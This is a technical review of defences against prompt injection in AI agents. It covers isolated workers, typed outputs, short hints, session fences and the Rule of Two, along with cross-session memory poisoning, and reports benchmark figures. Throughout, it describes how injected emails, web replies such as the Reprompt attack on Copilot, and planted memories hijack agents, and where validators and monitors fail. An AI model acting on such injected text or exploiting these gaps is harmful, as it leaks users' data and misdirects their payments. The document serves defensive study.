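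The context-minimisation pattern deletes the user's text partway through a task. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction meant to secure a large discount. The software has the model turn the request into a database query, then removes the customer's message before the model writes its reply from the query's results. Willison (2025), in a commentary that shares the paper's title, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, found this pattern slightly confusing. As he understands it, the pattern works only if none of the customer's wording can carry over into the results.

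Context minimisation therefore deals with direct injection but leaves fetched text in the context. The same step could protect the office assistant from injected instructions in its suppliers' emails if the software extracted the prices and then removed the emails from the context. AgentSys does something close to this for every tool result.

### How AgentSys works

The main agent in AgentSys never reads a raw tool result. For the weekly summary, it would work like this:

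1. The main agent requests the week's emails and declares the fields it wants back, such as each supplier's name, the product and the new price. It has to declare them before it knows anything about what the emails contain.
2. The software fetches the emails and gives them to a worker, a temporary agent with its own context window. The worker sees the emails, the list of fields and a short record of the tool calls so far. It doesn't see the employee's request or the main agent's history.
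3. The worker fills in the fields and returns them as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Ordinary code rejects any answer that it can't parse as JSON.
4. If the worker needs more information, it can call another tool, and a further worker reads the result. Before any call that could change something, such as sending an email, a language model called the validator decides whether to allow it. The validator sees the employee's request, the record of calls and the proposed call, but no raw tool results.
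5. The worker ends and the software drops its context. The main agent keeps only the returned fields.

If the validator rejects a call, a sanitiser deletes from the emails anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again. After a fixed number of retries, the worker stops and returns an error.

AgentSys's code checks that the answer is valid JSON, but not that it contains only the declared fields. The validator checks only workers' calls, so if an attacker's instruction reached the main agent in a returned field and the main agent obeyed, AgentSys would not stop it from sending the contracts.

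Declaring the fields first also excludes useful information that the main agent didn't expect. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that tells the agent to enter a code from the user's inbox. If the main agent asked only for a price and a delivery date, it might never learn about the code. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the fields are hard to choose for exploratory tasks.

### Results on AgentDojo

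Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys with GPT-4o-mini, removed parts of it in turn, and ran several other defences on the same model. Each figure is an average over AgentDojo's four suites.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 48.27% | 30.66% |
| AgentSys | 64.36% | 52.87% | 0.78% |
| Isolated workers alone | 56.10% | 52.61% | 2.19% |
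| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 62.49% | 50.19% | 8.62% |
| Isolation, with every result sanitised | 50.85% | 53.16% | 0.18% |
| PIGuard | 43.33% | 16.38% | 0.85% |
| Protect AI's detector | 40.64% | 23.98% | 6.84% |
| MELON | 57.61% | 17.36% | 0.89% |

The third row is the most relevant to containment. Isolated workers cut attack success from 30.66% to 2.19% without any component trying to recognise injections or suspicious actions. Adding the validator and sanitiser lowered it further, but both rely on a language model's judgement, and without isolation they let 8.62% of attacks through.

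The undefended result may come from an older version of the benchmark. The undefended agent's Workspace attack success rate of 17.92% is possible with 240 test cases but not 560, while the AgentSys rate of 0.36% is possible with 560 but not 240. A difference in versions can't explain the improvement, because the undefended agent's average attack success rate would still have been 26% even if every Workspace attack had failed.

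In runs without an attack, isolation alone reduced the share of tasks completed by about seven percentage points. Adding the validator and sanitiser more than made up the loss. Wen and colleagues credit the sanitiser with helping workers recover from injections, but that doesn't explain the gain here because these runs contained no injections. Restarting a worker may have corrected some ordinary mistakes. Chance could also account for part of the difference, since a single Banking task changes that suite's score by about six points.

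Attacks succeeded about as often against PIGuard (0.85%) as against AgentSys (0.78%), and the difference is too small to rank them. But agents using PIGuard completed only 16.38% of tasks under attack. A filter that withholds a poisoned email also withholds the price the employee asked for, whereas a worker can often still extract it. *AutoDojo* found that, even without attacks, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector each reduced the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested. Its adaptive attacks also got past PIGuard far more often than fixed ones did, but its tests did not include AgentSys.

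Among the defences that restrict actions, CaMeL stopped every attack in Wen and colleagues' tests but completed only 29.97% of tasks, while Progent completed 63.42% and let through 7.17% of attacks.

Wen and colleagues also argue that a shorter context helps the model concentrate on long tasks. AgentSys did better than the undefended agent on tasks with more than three tool calls, which contributed 24.58 points to its overall score, compared with 19.08 for the undefended agent. It did worse on shorter tasks, which contributed 39.78 points, compared with 44.46. Its overall score of 64.36% was therefore only slightly higher than the undefended agent's 63.54%. It also used 3.25 million tokens in these tests, about four times as many as the undefended agent.

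### Other models

The table gives the results for the other five models. The utility figures are for runs without an attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentSys | Utility, no defence | Utility, AgentSys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.68% | 2.54% | 70.86% | 76.68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.90% | 4.08% | 74.49% | 72.68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.11% | 3.45% | 38.15% | 26.40% |
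| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.84% | 1.15% | 86.31% | 84.12% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.79% | 0.28% | 84.75% | 74.87% |

AgentSys reduced attack success on every model, but it improved utility only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-5.1 result is the least encouraging for firms with recent models, because AgentSys prevented only another 3.5 in every hundred attacks and lowered utility by ten points. GPT-5.1 already resisted most of these fixed attacks without it. The added protection could still be worth the lost utility for an agent that makes payments.

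### Attacks designed for AgentSys

Wen and colleagues then attacked the channel between the worker and the main agent, again with GPT-4o-mini. A hand-written injection told the worker to add an extra field containing the attacker's instruction. This raised the attack success rate from 0.78% to 1.43%. PAIR, a program in which a language model rewrites an injection after each failure, raised the rate to 2.06%.

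Almost all of the increase was in the Banking suite, where the rate rose from 2.78% to 6.94% (from 4 to 10 of 144 cases). The rate stayed below 1% in each of the other three suites.

These are good results against an attacker who knows the design, although the attacks were much less intensive than those that Nasr and colleagues used on filters. Wen and colleagues compare the 2.06% with the undefended agent's 30.66%, but they measured the 30.66% with the standard attack, so the comparison doesn't show how much protection AgentSys gives against PAIR. The hand-written attack also didn't target the validator. A worker that has read the attacker's email writes the arguments of each proposed call, and the validator reads them, so an attacker could try to influence the validator through those arguments.

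### Attacker wording in returned fields

A field for a supplier's name can hold any text, including an instruction. Wen and colleagues regard this as the main remaining weakness of AgentSys. Once such a field reaches the main agent, it stays in the context window for the rest of the task, so the agent is again repeatedly exposed to untrusted text, though on a smaller scale.

Strictly limiting the length of untrusted text may not be enough to prevent prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could read untrusted documentation as a list of method names, each with at most 30 characters. Willison doubts that this is safe, because a creative attacker could invent a method name that reads like a command to delete files. He assumes that an attacker who gets any text into a prompt controls everything the model then produces.

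*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quarantined agent that returns no free text. The agent can send only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed set. The design also caps the length of any list the agent returns, so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

They built three agents this way. A shopping agent receives two scores out of ten for each product review, for how strongly the review supports the product and for how relevant it is. It uses the median scores, which limits the effect of any single review. A calendar agent receives meeting times from a fixed set of slots. A bug-fixing agent receives the type of bug and the file and line numbers where the bug may be, but not the bug report.

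| Agent | Utility, no defence | Utility, typed values only | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, typed values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the privileged agent never receives a sentence from the attacker. How much usefulness the agent loses depends on how well the task fits into numbers and categories. Meeting times fit easily, but a bug report often explains the problem in ways that line numbers can't convey. Someone also has to design the fields for each kind of task, and Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find suitable fields for bug fixing.

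For the weekly summary, the price could be limited to a number and the supplier to a choice from the firm's existing list. The attacker could still supply a false price, but Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their threat model.

### Twin Agent and short hints

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets a small amount of free text pass from one agent to another. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted material but can't take privileged actions, which are left to a Safe Agent that never reads the material. At each step, the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far and can send it a hint about what to do next. The software limits each hint to 100 characters in most of the tests and 200 on AgentDojo. A detector also checks each hint, and the Safe Agent's prompt includes a reminder not to trust hints.

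The hint can be short because both agents already know the history of the task. To fix a bug, for example, the Safe Agent may need to know only which function to inspect next. Security depends on the assumption that a short injection is unlikely to fool both the detector and a strong model.

Hu and colleagues tested the bug-fixing agent on 232 tasks with GPT-5.2. Without a defence, it solved 61.2% of them, and 97.0% of attacks succeeded. Twin Agent solved 62.5%, and no standard attack succeeded. A version that allowed no communication between the agents solved no tasks, because the Safe Agent didn't know what the bug was. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent reduced attack success from 41.5% to 0.1%. Overall utility rose from 61.9% to 62.9%, but utility in the Slack suite fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

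They also designed an attack against Twin Agent, using PAIR to write hints that might persuade the Safe Agent to delete a file or write a secret code. They then planted instructions in the bug report for the Explore Agent to pass those hints on, and it complied every time. None of the hints made the Safe Agent take the harmful action at its next step, but over whole tasks the attack succeeded in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%.

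The difference between one step and a whole task is consistent with repeated exposure, because a hijacked Explore Agent can send a new hint at every step. When Hu and colleagues reran the 11 successful cases five times each, none of the 55 runs succeeded. If particular hints reliably worked on particular tasks, at least some of the reruns should have succeeded. Success seems to have depended largely on chance, which makes the independent-chances formula more plausible for Twin Agent than for an injection that always works or always fails.

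In a smaller test, longer hints improved utility but also made attacks more successful. A firm could therefore adjust the length limit to suit the task, which is easier than designing a set of fields. However, Jacob and colleagues can rule out attacker instructions by construction, while Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might defeat their design. Twin Agent with short hints costs about twice as much to run as an undefended agent.

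### Harm before a worker ends

Dropping a worker's context does not undo what the worker has already done. Wen and colleagues attribute some of the attacks that succeeded against worker isolation alone to malicious tool calls by the workers themselves. The validator is meant to stop such calls, but it skips tools that only read data. A language model classifies tools by whether they can change something, and it treats unclear cases as if they can.

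A hijacked worker may therefore be able to open the contracts without any check, because opening a file changes nothing. Fetching a web page may also count as reading, yet the page's address can carry private data to whoever runs the website. A worker with both tools could leak a contract and then end on schedule. The firm could prevent this by taking tools away from workers, as Willison does with his quarantined model, but then a worker couldn't follow a supplier's link to a price list.

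Even a model without tools can do harm if its output leaves the firm. In a case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a quarantined model uses private information to draft a reply to an email. An injection in that email could make the model hide extra private data in the draft, for example in invisible characters. The privileged model would then send the draft without reading it. Shortening the quarantined model's lifetime would not prevent this, because the leak takes only one decision. The software would instead have to limit which private data the model receives.

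### Narrow contexts can hide the whole

Splitting a task between agents also means each one sees less of it. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested whether this makes harmful requests harder to recognise. They gave 100 harmful browser tasks to a single GPT-4o agent and to teams in which a coordinator passed small steps to specialists, such as one that only fills in forms.

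The single agent completed 10% of the harmful tasks. Teams with two, three and four specialists completed 38%, 27% and 31%. The teams also did slightly better on harmless tasks, so the usual performance tests would not have revealed the problem. Hagag and colleagues think that dividing a task leaves fewer signs of harm in each part, because filling in one form looks innocent to an agent that hasn't been told what the form is for.

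The effect depended on the arrangement and the model. A coordinator with a single general-purpose executor completed only 5% of the harmful requests, and a team whose members could all see the full task completed 7%. GPT-5.4 did not exceed 3% in any arrangement on the browser tasks. But on code-writing tasks, a chain of four GPT-4o specialists completed 42.5%, compared with 9.4% for a single agent.

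The user was the attacker in all of these tests, and Hagag and colleagues explicitly exclude indirect injection, so their results don't show that AgentSys or Twin Agent makes injection more likely to succeed. The main agent and the validator in AgentSys also have the user's whole request, whereas the specialists in these tests took instructions from a coordinator that was itself following a harmful request.

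The same weakness could still affect an agent that reads other people's text. Suppose one planted email gives a supplier's new bank details and another says that an invoice is overdue. Separate workers would return an account number and an amount, and both would look ordinary. A model that read both emails in full might notice that they came from the same unfamiliar address, or that the wording was strange. The main agent would see only the account number and the amount. The firm could have the workers return each sender's address as well, but only if it had thought to ask for it before the emails arrived.

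## Starting a new session after reading untrusted text

AgentSys and Twin Agent separate reading from acting within one task. A firm can also separate them by using different sessions. The office assistant would read the suppliers' emails in one session, and send mail or change files only in a new session that doesn't contain those emails. This works with an ordinary agent, but only if nothing from the first session carries over into the new one.

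### What a fresh session drops and what returns

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a design rule for AI agents, describes a new session as one with "a fresh context window". But the software can load saved text into that window before the model runs, and the user's next message may include text pasted from an email.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) sets a stricter condition, that starting a new session must clear everything the model retains from untrusted text, not only the visible context. In practice, a session is fresh with respect to a planted email if its context contains no text from that email and no free text that a model wrote after reading it. The new session can still receive numbers and choices from a fixed list, as in the agents that Jacob and colleagues built.

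| Part of the old session | In a fresh session |
|---|---|
| Messages, tool results and the model's own answers | Dropped |
| The developer's instructions and the list of tools | Return unchanged |
| Permissions withdrawn when the agent read the email | Return, but only after the email has gone |
| Saved notes, files and settings | Return only if no untrusted text influenced them |
| The user's next request | Allowed if the user wrote it and pasted nothing into it |

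Agents that run all the time often load material saved from earlier sessions into new ones, so starting a new session may not remove an injection. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw and similar agents reload their memory and configuration files at every startup and treat them as authoritative. If an injection has changed one of those files, the next session is compromised from the start, even if its conversation looks empty.

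The definition covers text and permissions only. The machine may be the same one as before, along with any malware the old session installed.

### Summaries, resumed chats and handover notes

Replacing a long conversation with a summary to save space doesn't start a fresh session. The summary might record a planted instruction as something the employee wanted. The software can't reliably tell when this has happened, so it should not restore any permissions when it replaces the conversation.

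A resumed chat reloads its old history, so it is still the same session even if a month has passed and the provider has started a new machine for it.

A handover note from the old session to the new one, such as "prices checked, two suppliers still to answer", has the same weakness as a summary. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) gives some evidence of how well planted text survives this kind of handover. A team of agents processed a firm's invoices, and one supplier's email contained a planted note about changing that supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs, the planted note reached the coordinating agent after two other agents had passed it on. These handovers were between agents, not sessions, but in both cases a model that has read the attacker's text writes what the next model reads.

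A second task in the same conversation is the easiest case to miss. The employee asks for the weekly summary, reads it, then asks the assistant to send a contract to the firm's lawyer. The employee sees this as a new job, but the supplier emails are still in the context window. Dongol analyses an agent that loses its sending tool when it reads an email and gets it back when the user makes the next request. Instructions in the old email can then make the agent use the restored tool to leak private data. Starting a fresh session for each request prevents this leak.

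### Reprompt

Closing a chat window doesn't necessarily end a session either. *Reprompt* (2026), by the security firm Varonis, describes an attack that exploited a flaw the firm found in Microsoft Copilot. The attack began when the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link opened Copilot with a message already filled in, as "Summarize with AI" buttons do, and the message made Copilot contact the attacker's server.

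Each reply from the server contained a new instruction, which Copilot followed before sending back the answer. The attacker could ask for the user's name, then their location, then a summary of their last conversation, choosing each question based on earlier answers. Inspecting the first message would not have shown what the attacker was going to take. The exchange continued after the user closed the chat, because their signed-in connection to Copilot remained valid.

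Windows Central (2026) reports that Varonis told Microsoft about the flaw in August 2025 and that Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026. It affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Unlike EchoLeak, Reprompt became more useful to the attacker the longer it ran. If Copilot had lost its permission to fetch web pages as soon as it read the server's first reply, the attacker would have learned only what the first request contained. The software would have had to remove that permission automatically, since the victim had no reason to think anything was still running.

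### The Rule of Two

Meta proposes that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta's rule builds on Willison's warning about a similar combination. His version of property C covered only sending data out, but Meta's also includes actions such as deleting a file or saving a note. If a task needs all three properties and the developer can't divide it between sessions, the agent must not work autonomously under the rule. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

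Because the rule counts properties per session, a new session resets the count. This makes sense if the planted email is no longer in the agent's context when the agent gets the missing property. But Meta doesn't specify what one session may pass to the next, and a handover note can bring back property A without anyone noticing.

For the office assistant, the three permitted combinations look like this:

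| Session | What it can do | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read suppliers' emails, compare them with the contracts and show the employee a summary | Send mail, save notes or change files without approval |
| B and C | Open a contract and send it to the firm's lawyer | Read suppliers' emails, or text derived from them |
| A and C | Research suppliers on public websites and fill in forms | Open the mailbox, the contracts or the firm's notes |

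The assistant can't handle the mailbox in an A and C session because the mailbox is private, so the weekly summary belongs in an A and B session. If the employee then wants to tell the manager about a price change, they can open a B and C session and type the request. But if they paste in the summary, or the new session loads it from a file, the new session has all three properties.

Web requests can leak data too, so removing the email tool alone does not remove property C. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent may visit only web addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it constructed itself.

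Meta also allows an agent to change combination within a session. For example, it could browse the web under A and C, then permanently disable communication before opening internal systems. Dongol analyses almost the same sequence, in which an agent reads an untrusted email, gives up its sending tool and then reads a secret. The secret is safe, but an injection can act before the agent gives up the tool and send out private data already in the agent's memory. The switch is therefore safe only if the session begins with no private data, which rules out an assistant that loads the employee's notes at startup. An agent that has only disabled communication can also still change state, so it could save the false payment details.

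Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's answer. The firm also has to classify its own systems correctly. If it doesn't count the supplier notes as sensitive, an A and C session could corrupt them without breaking the rule.

### A proof about withdrawn permissions

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) proves what a firm gains by withdrawing an agent's permissions until a new session starts. The proof compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same permissions, but whose model treats untrusted text only as data and never obeys it.

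Dongol defines three properties. Relative security means that if the attacker can use the real agent to tell private values apart, they can also do so using the reference agent. Relative integrity means that if the attacker can cause a sequence of actions in the real agent, they can also cause it in the reference agent. Relative robustness is stronger than the other two combined, because the same runs of the reference agent must reproduce both the leak and the actions.

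For integrity, let $\mathrm{TE}(\tau)$ be the ordered list of trusted inputs and actions in a run $\tau$ of the real agent. Whenever something other than the trusted inputs could have changed that list, there must be a run $\hat\tau$ of the reference agent, starting with the same memory and trusted inputs, for which

$$\mathrm{TE}(\hat\tau) = \mathrm{TE}(\tau)$$

The attacker's text may differ between the two runs. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay the invoice in the latest email. An injection that redirects the payment to the attacker doesn't violate relative integrity, because a false invoice naming the attacker would have had the same effect on the reference agent. An injection that adds a second payment does, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice.

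The defence is a "session fence". When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and it returns them only at a fresh session. If $U$ is the untrusted text in the context, $T$ the set of tools the agent may use now and $F$ the set of tools behind the fence, then at every moment

$$U \neq \varnothing \implies T \cap F = \varnothing$$

The context starts empty, and untrusted text can enter it only through a read that the monitor allows. The monitor removes the tools in $F$ at the same step, and they stay unavailable until a fresh session empties $U$. The monitor therefore refuses any call to them that an injection requests. A refused call has no effect, and the agent continues with its plan as the reference agent would.

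An agent behind a session fence therefore has all three properties, regardless of its plan or which text its model mistakes for instructions. The proof checker Isabelle verified this result. The same paper applies these properties to programs split between a protected hardware enclave and an untrusted computer.

The result depends on several assumptions, which Dongol sets out across the two papers:

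- A trusted planner fixes the agent's steps before it reads anything untrusted.
- Each instruction the model obeys produces one tool call, and the agent doesn't store the result.
- The moments at which the model obeys don't depend on private data or on earlier refusals.
- The fence covers every tool an injection could call, and nothing the user says can restore one early.
- The monitor checks every call and every read, and the attacker sees neither refusals nor timing.
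- A fresh session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text.
- If the agent runs indefinitely, the model doesn't go on obeying injections forever.

The theorem requires a fixed plan, so it doesn't cover the office assistant in its ordinary form, whose model chooses each call after reading the last result. It would cover an agent that plans first, as CaMeL does. It also doesn't cover an exchange like Reprompt, in which the attacker's server answered each request with a new instruction. A fence might well have interrupted that exchange, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

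The assumption about fresh sessions is the one developers are most likely to break by accident. In Dongol's model, a new session empties the context but keeps the plan's variables, which may still contain text from the email. This is harmless there because the LLM follows only instructions in its context. But if a real agent copies one of those variables into the next prompt, it can put the email's text back in the LLM's context after the tools have been restored.

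### Agents that each obey the rule

A group of agents can have all three properties even if each agent has only two. Alhindi built an accounts team of five agents on seL4, a small operating system kernel with machine-checked security proofs. The kernel prevents an agent from using a tool or handing work to another agent without a specific permission.

The email agent could read suppliers' emails and do little else. The invoice, approval, payment and coordinating agents could see private records and change something, but could not read email, so all five agents obeyed the Rule of Two. But the email agent passed text to the invoice agent, which passed text to the coordinating agent and wrote to a ledger that the approval and payment agents could read.

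Alhindi's check finds such paths before the team starts. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. By following the arrows, it finds the set $R_U$ of agents that untrusted text can reach and the set $R_P$ that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

$$\exists\, a \in R_U \cap R_P \ \text{ such that } a \text{ can change state or send something out}$$

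Four of the five agents met this condition. Alhindi then tested the team with the planted note about a supplier's bank account, and tested a second version of the team in which ordinary code replaced the email agent. The code extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier.

| Outcome in 40 runs | Original team | Team with the extractor |
|---|---|---|
| The note reached the coordinator | 23 | 0 |
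| A supplier's bank account changed | 7 | 0 |
| The team paid the attacker | 0 | 0 |

The original team paid the attacker nothing because it had approved the invoices with the old bank details before the change. The next payment to the supplier would have used the false details. The second team's zeros follow from its design, since no model read the note.

The test used one team, one email and GPT-4o-mini, so the rates are weak evidence about other agents. The check doesn't depend on the model, because it finds the paths that text could take rather than measuring how often a model would pass the text on. It requires the team's structure in advance, so it can't be used on teams whose agents create other agents as they work.

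A firm could use the same method on a series of sessions by treating each session as an agent and drawing an arrow wherever a later session loads something an earlier one wrote. If a B and C session loads the office assistant's saved summary of the emails, the check would flag that session. It would not flag the session if the employee instead read the summary and typed a new request.

### Attacks spread over several sessions

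An attack can also continue across sessions until it has the permissions it needs. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that never had access to both files and the network in the same session. Each session began with a fresh conversation, but the software automatically loaded the agent's memory. The attack collected private data in one session, kept it in memory and sent it out in a later one, even if sessions in between lacked the right tools.

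The complete attack succeeded in 71.7% to 94.7% of runs, depending on which of four small open models the agent used. In OpenClaw, it succeeded in 85% of runs with each of two models. Without the trigger that started the attack, the agents attempted the final step in at most 0.7% of runs.

These rates don't apply to ordinary prompt injection. Dai and colleagues assumed that the attacker had secretly trained the behaviour into a model and published that model for others to download. The trigger had to appear only once, and could in practice arrive in text that the agent fetched, but an ordinary model hasn't been trained to carry out the remaining steps. The experiment doesn't show how often planted text alone could make an ordinary model carry them out.

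The attack shows a flaw in counting only an agent's tools. The session that sent out the data had private data in its memory, along with a record of the attack's progress, but a count of its tools would show network access and no private data. If the firm counts memory that an attacker may have influenced as both private and untrusted, the session has all three properties and needs supervision.

Counting memory properly is burdensome, though, because a firm that can't tell which memories are clean would have to supervise every session that loads them and can also act. To get the full benefit of separate sessions, the firm would have to start them without those memories or find a way to check the memories first.

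### The cost to long tasks

A session fence blocks legitimate actions as well as injected ones. Dongol models a banking task from AgentDojo in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to pay the attacker too. The fence blocks both payments. A list of approved payees would let the legitimate payment through, but an injection could still make the agent pay an approved supplier twice.

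The proof can't measure this loss, because the reference agent is under the same restrictions and loses the same payments. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refused every call would also pass, so developers have to test separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

A fresh session can use the payment tool again, but it lacks the information the agent needs to make the payment. For a bill, an amount and a payee from a fixed list may be enough, but a long task usually needs more. Suppose onboarding a supplier takes six steps, and each requires the assistant to read a reply and then change a record. Strict separation would take six sessions for reading and six for acting, and each acting session would need information about what had already happened. Without it, the agent could be unable to continue, as Twin Agent's Safe Agent was when it received no hints.

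The new session can safely receive the employee's own typed messages, a checklist of completed steps and a record of earlier actions, provided that the record contains no wording from a supplier. But it can't receive the model's account of why a supplier objected to a clause, even though the next step may depend on that account.

The firm can keep the old session open for questions about the emails without losing the protection, as long as that session's permissions stay withdrawn and a separate session handles actions. The employee then relays decisions from the old session to the new one. This suits someone who is already following the work, but it takes more effort than a single conversation and relies on them not to copy text from the old session into the new one.

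If a task needs its whole history and includes only a few consequential actions, it is probably better to stay in one session and have the employee approve each of those actions. Meta acknowledges that approval works poorly for some uses, such as an agent that runs in the background with nobody watching. If such an agent also reads outside text and handles private data, it must work with either less history or less power to act.

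## How injected instructions survive the end of a session

The note the office assistant saved with the false payment details remains after the session ends, and a later session may load it when the employee asks about an invoice. In 2026, several research groups measured how often injections pass from one session to another this way.

### Four stages

Xie and colleagues call the attack cross-session stored prompt injection and divide it into four stages:

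1. Injection: the attacker's text reaches the agent through an ordinary channel, such as a message, a web page or a tool result.
2. Persistence: the agent saves something based on that text in a memory, file or database that outlasts the session.
3. Re-entry: a later session loads what the agent saved into its context window.
4. Activation: the loaded text changes an answer, a decision or a tool call in the way the attacker wanted.

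The attacker takes part only in the first stage. They cannot edit the agent's memory directly, and they do not need to know what the user will ask later. The saved text may look nothing like the original. After reading a long planted passage about a supplier's change of bank, the agent might save only the supplier's name and an account number.

Xie and colleagues compare this to stored cross-site scripting, an older attack on websites. An attacker posts a comment containing code, which the website saves in its database. When other people open the page, their browsers run the code, even if the attacker is offline. The comparison shows why checking each session separately isn't enough. But a browser runs the saved code every time it loads the page, whereas an agent may never load the saved text, or may load it and ignore it.

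Whether the text comes back depends on where the agent saved it. *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw load plain-text memory files at the start of every session, and that the agents can edit these files. Anything an injection adds to such a file is therefore loaded again in each new session. Other stored text returns only if the software or the agent retrieves it, for example by searching a memory store or opening a file. If the false payment details are in a searchable store, a request to pay the supplier will probably bring them up, but a request to translate a letter probably won't.

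### An experiment that ended the session

Xie and colleagues built a test agent similar to OpenClaw, with a memory, a folder of working files and 14 tools in each of three settings: online shopping, travel and finance. They ran each of their benchmark's 486 cases three times, starting every run in a clean sandbox. The agent first received a request containing the attacker's text, and might save something as a result. The researchers then ended the session, discarded its conversation history and kept only the contents of the sandbox. They then started a new session with an ordinary, harmless request.

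Suppose there are $N$ attempts. The agent saves the attacker's content in $N_W$ of them, a later session loads it in $N_I$, and it has the intended effect in $N_A$. The overall success rate is then the product of the rates at the three steps:

$$\frac{N_A}{N} = \frac{N_W}{N} \times \frac{N_I}{N_W} \times \frac{N_A}{N_I}$$

On average, the agent saved the content in 77.4% of attempts, the new session loaded it in 86.3% of those cases, and the loaded content took effect 64.6% of the time. Overall, 41.9% of attacks succeeded. This differs slightly from the product of the three averages, about 43%, because each is an average over several models and settings. The table gives each model's average over the three settings.

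| Model | Saved | Loaded, if saved | Took effect, if loaded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 48% | 96% | 89% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68% | 89% | 79% | 47% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 83% | 78% | 63% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 72% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 98% | 67% | 64% |

GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 have the same overall rate for different reasons. GLM-5.1 saved the attacker's content to memory only about half the time, but usually acted on what it saved. MiniMax-M2.7 saved much more but acted on a smaller share of it. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest overall rate even though it saved almost everything. Because it is a small model, its failure to act on that content may reflect limited ability more than caution.

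Explicit refusals accounted for 71.3% of the failures to save. In 79.4% of the cases where the agent had saved the content but the new session didn't load it, this was because the agent never searched its memory. That is weak protection, since an agent that uses its memory more diligently would lose that protection.

State that loads automatically re-entered the context every time, while state that the agent had to retrieve re-entered about half the time. The 86.3% average therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of the two, and roughly three quarters of the saved injections must have been in automatically loaded state. For an agent with only retrieved state, the overall success rate would be about 25% if the other two rates stayed the same.

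The attacker's goal mattered even more. Attacks meant to plant a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for those meant to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for those meant to change its preferences. Xie and colleagues suggest that an agent readily accepts a stored fact as background knowledge, whereas a planted preference has to override the criteria the agent already uses to decide. The false payment details are a planted fact, and an agent that acted on them would carry out the employee's request using the wrong account number.

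Two features of the experiment limit what a firm can conclude from the 41.9%. The attacker's text arrived in a request to the agent, as it does with a "Summarize with AI" button, so the share that the agent saved may not apply to text in a fetched email. Xie and colleagues also give no success rate for the same attacks within a single session, so the result shows that ending a session often fails to stop an attack, but not how many attacks it stops.

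In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in an agent's memory about which tools to use, cleared the conversation history, and gave the agent harmless tasks. Agents with malicious memory chose an unsafe tool in 97% to 100% of trials and called tools in a forbidden order in 53% to 69%. Agents with an empty or harmless memory never did either, so the stored text caused the change. But each unsafe tool had a safe counterpart for the same job, so the planted instruction only had to make the agent swap one for the other. That is probably easier than making it do something unrelated to the task.

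### Planting a memory with one email

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested injections that arrive by email. They placed one malicious email among harmless ones on a working mail server and had the agent check the inbox. The attacker had one attempt and no feedback. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved a false memory, gave the user no sign that it had done so, and acted on the memory in a later session.

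Handwritten attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues then trained a small model to write the attack emails, letting it practise on a simulated agent, and tested it on 56 new cases. When the agents checked the inbox on a schedule in the background, the emails succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against the researchers' own agent, which was built with Anthropic's Claude Code development kit and ran on Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked the agent to check the inbox, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%.

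An evaluation based on the handwritten emails would have rated both agents perfectly safe. The result depended on how much the attacker had prepared, as with the adaptive attacks on filters.

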